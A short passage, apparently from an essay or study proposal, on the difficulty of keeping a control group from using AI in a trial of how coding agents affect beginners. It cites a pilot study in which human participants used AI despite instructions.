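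Keeping one group away from AI would be difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About 25% still did after explicit warnings, so the researchers moved to another platform and recorded screens. Few students would accept six months of screen recording, so the group working by hand might have to code in supervised sessions. Agents would also improve during the trial, so the final tests should use the newest ones available, whose errors the beginners will have to find at work.
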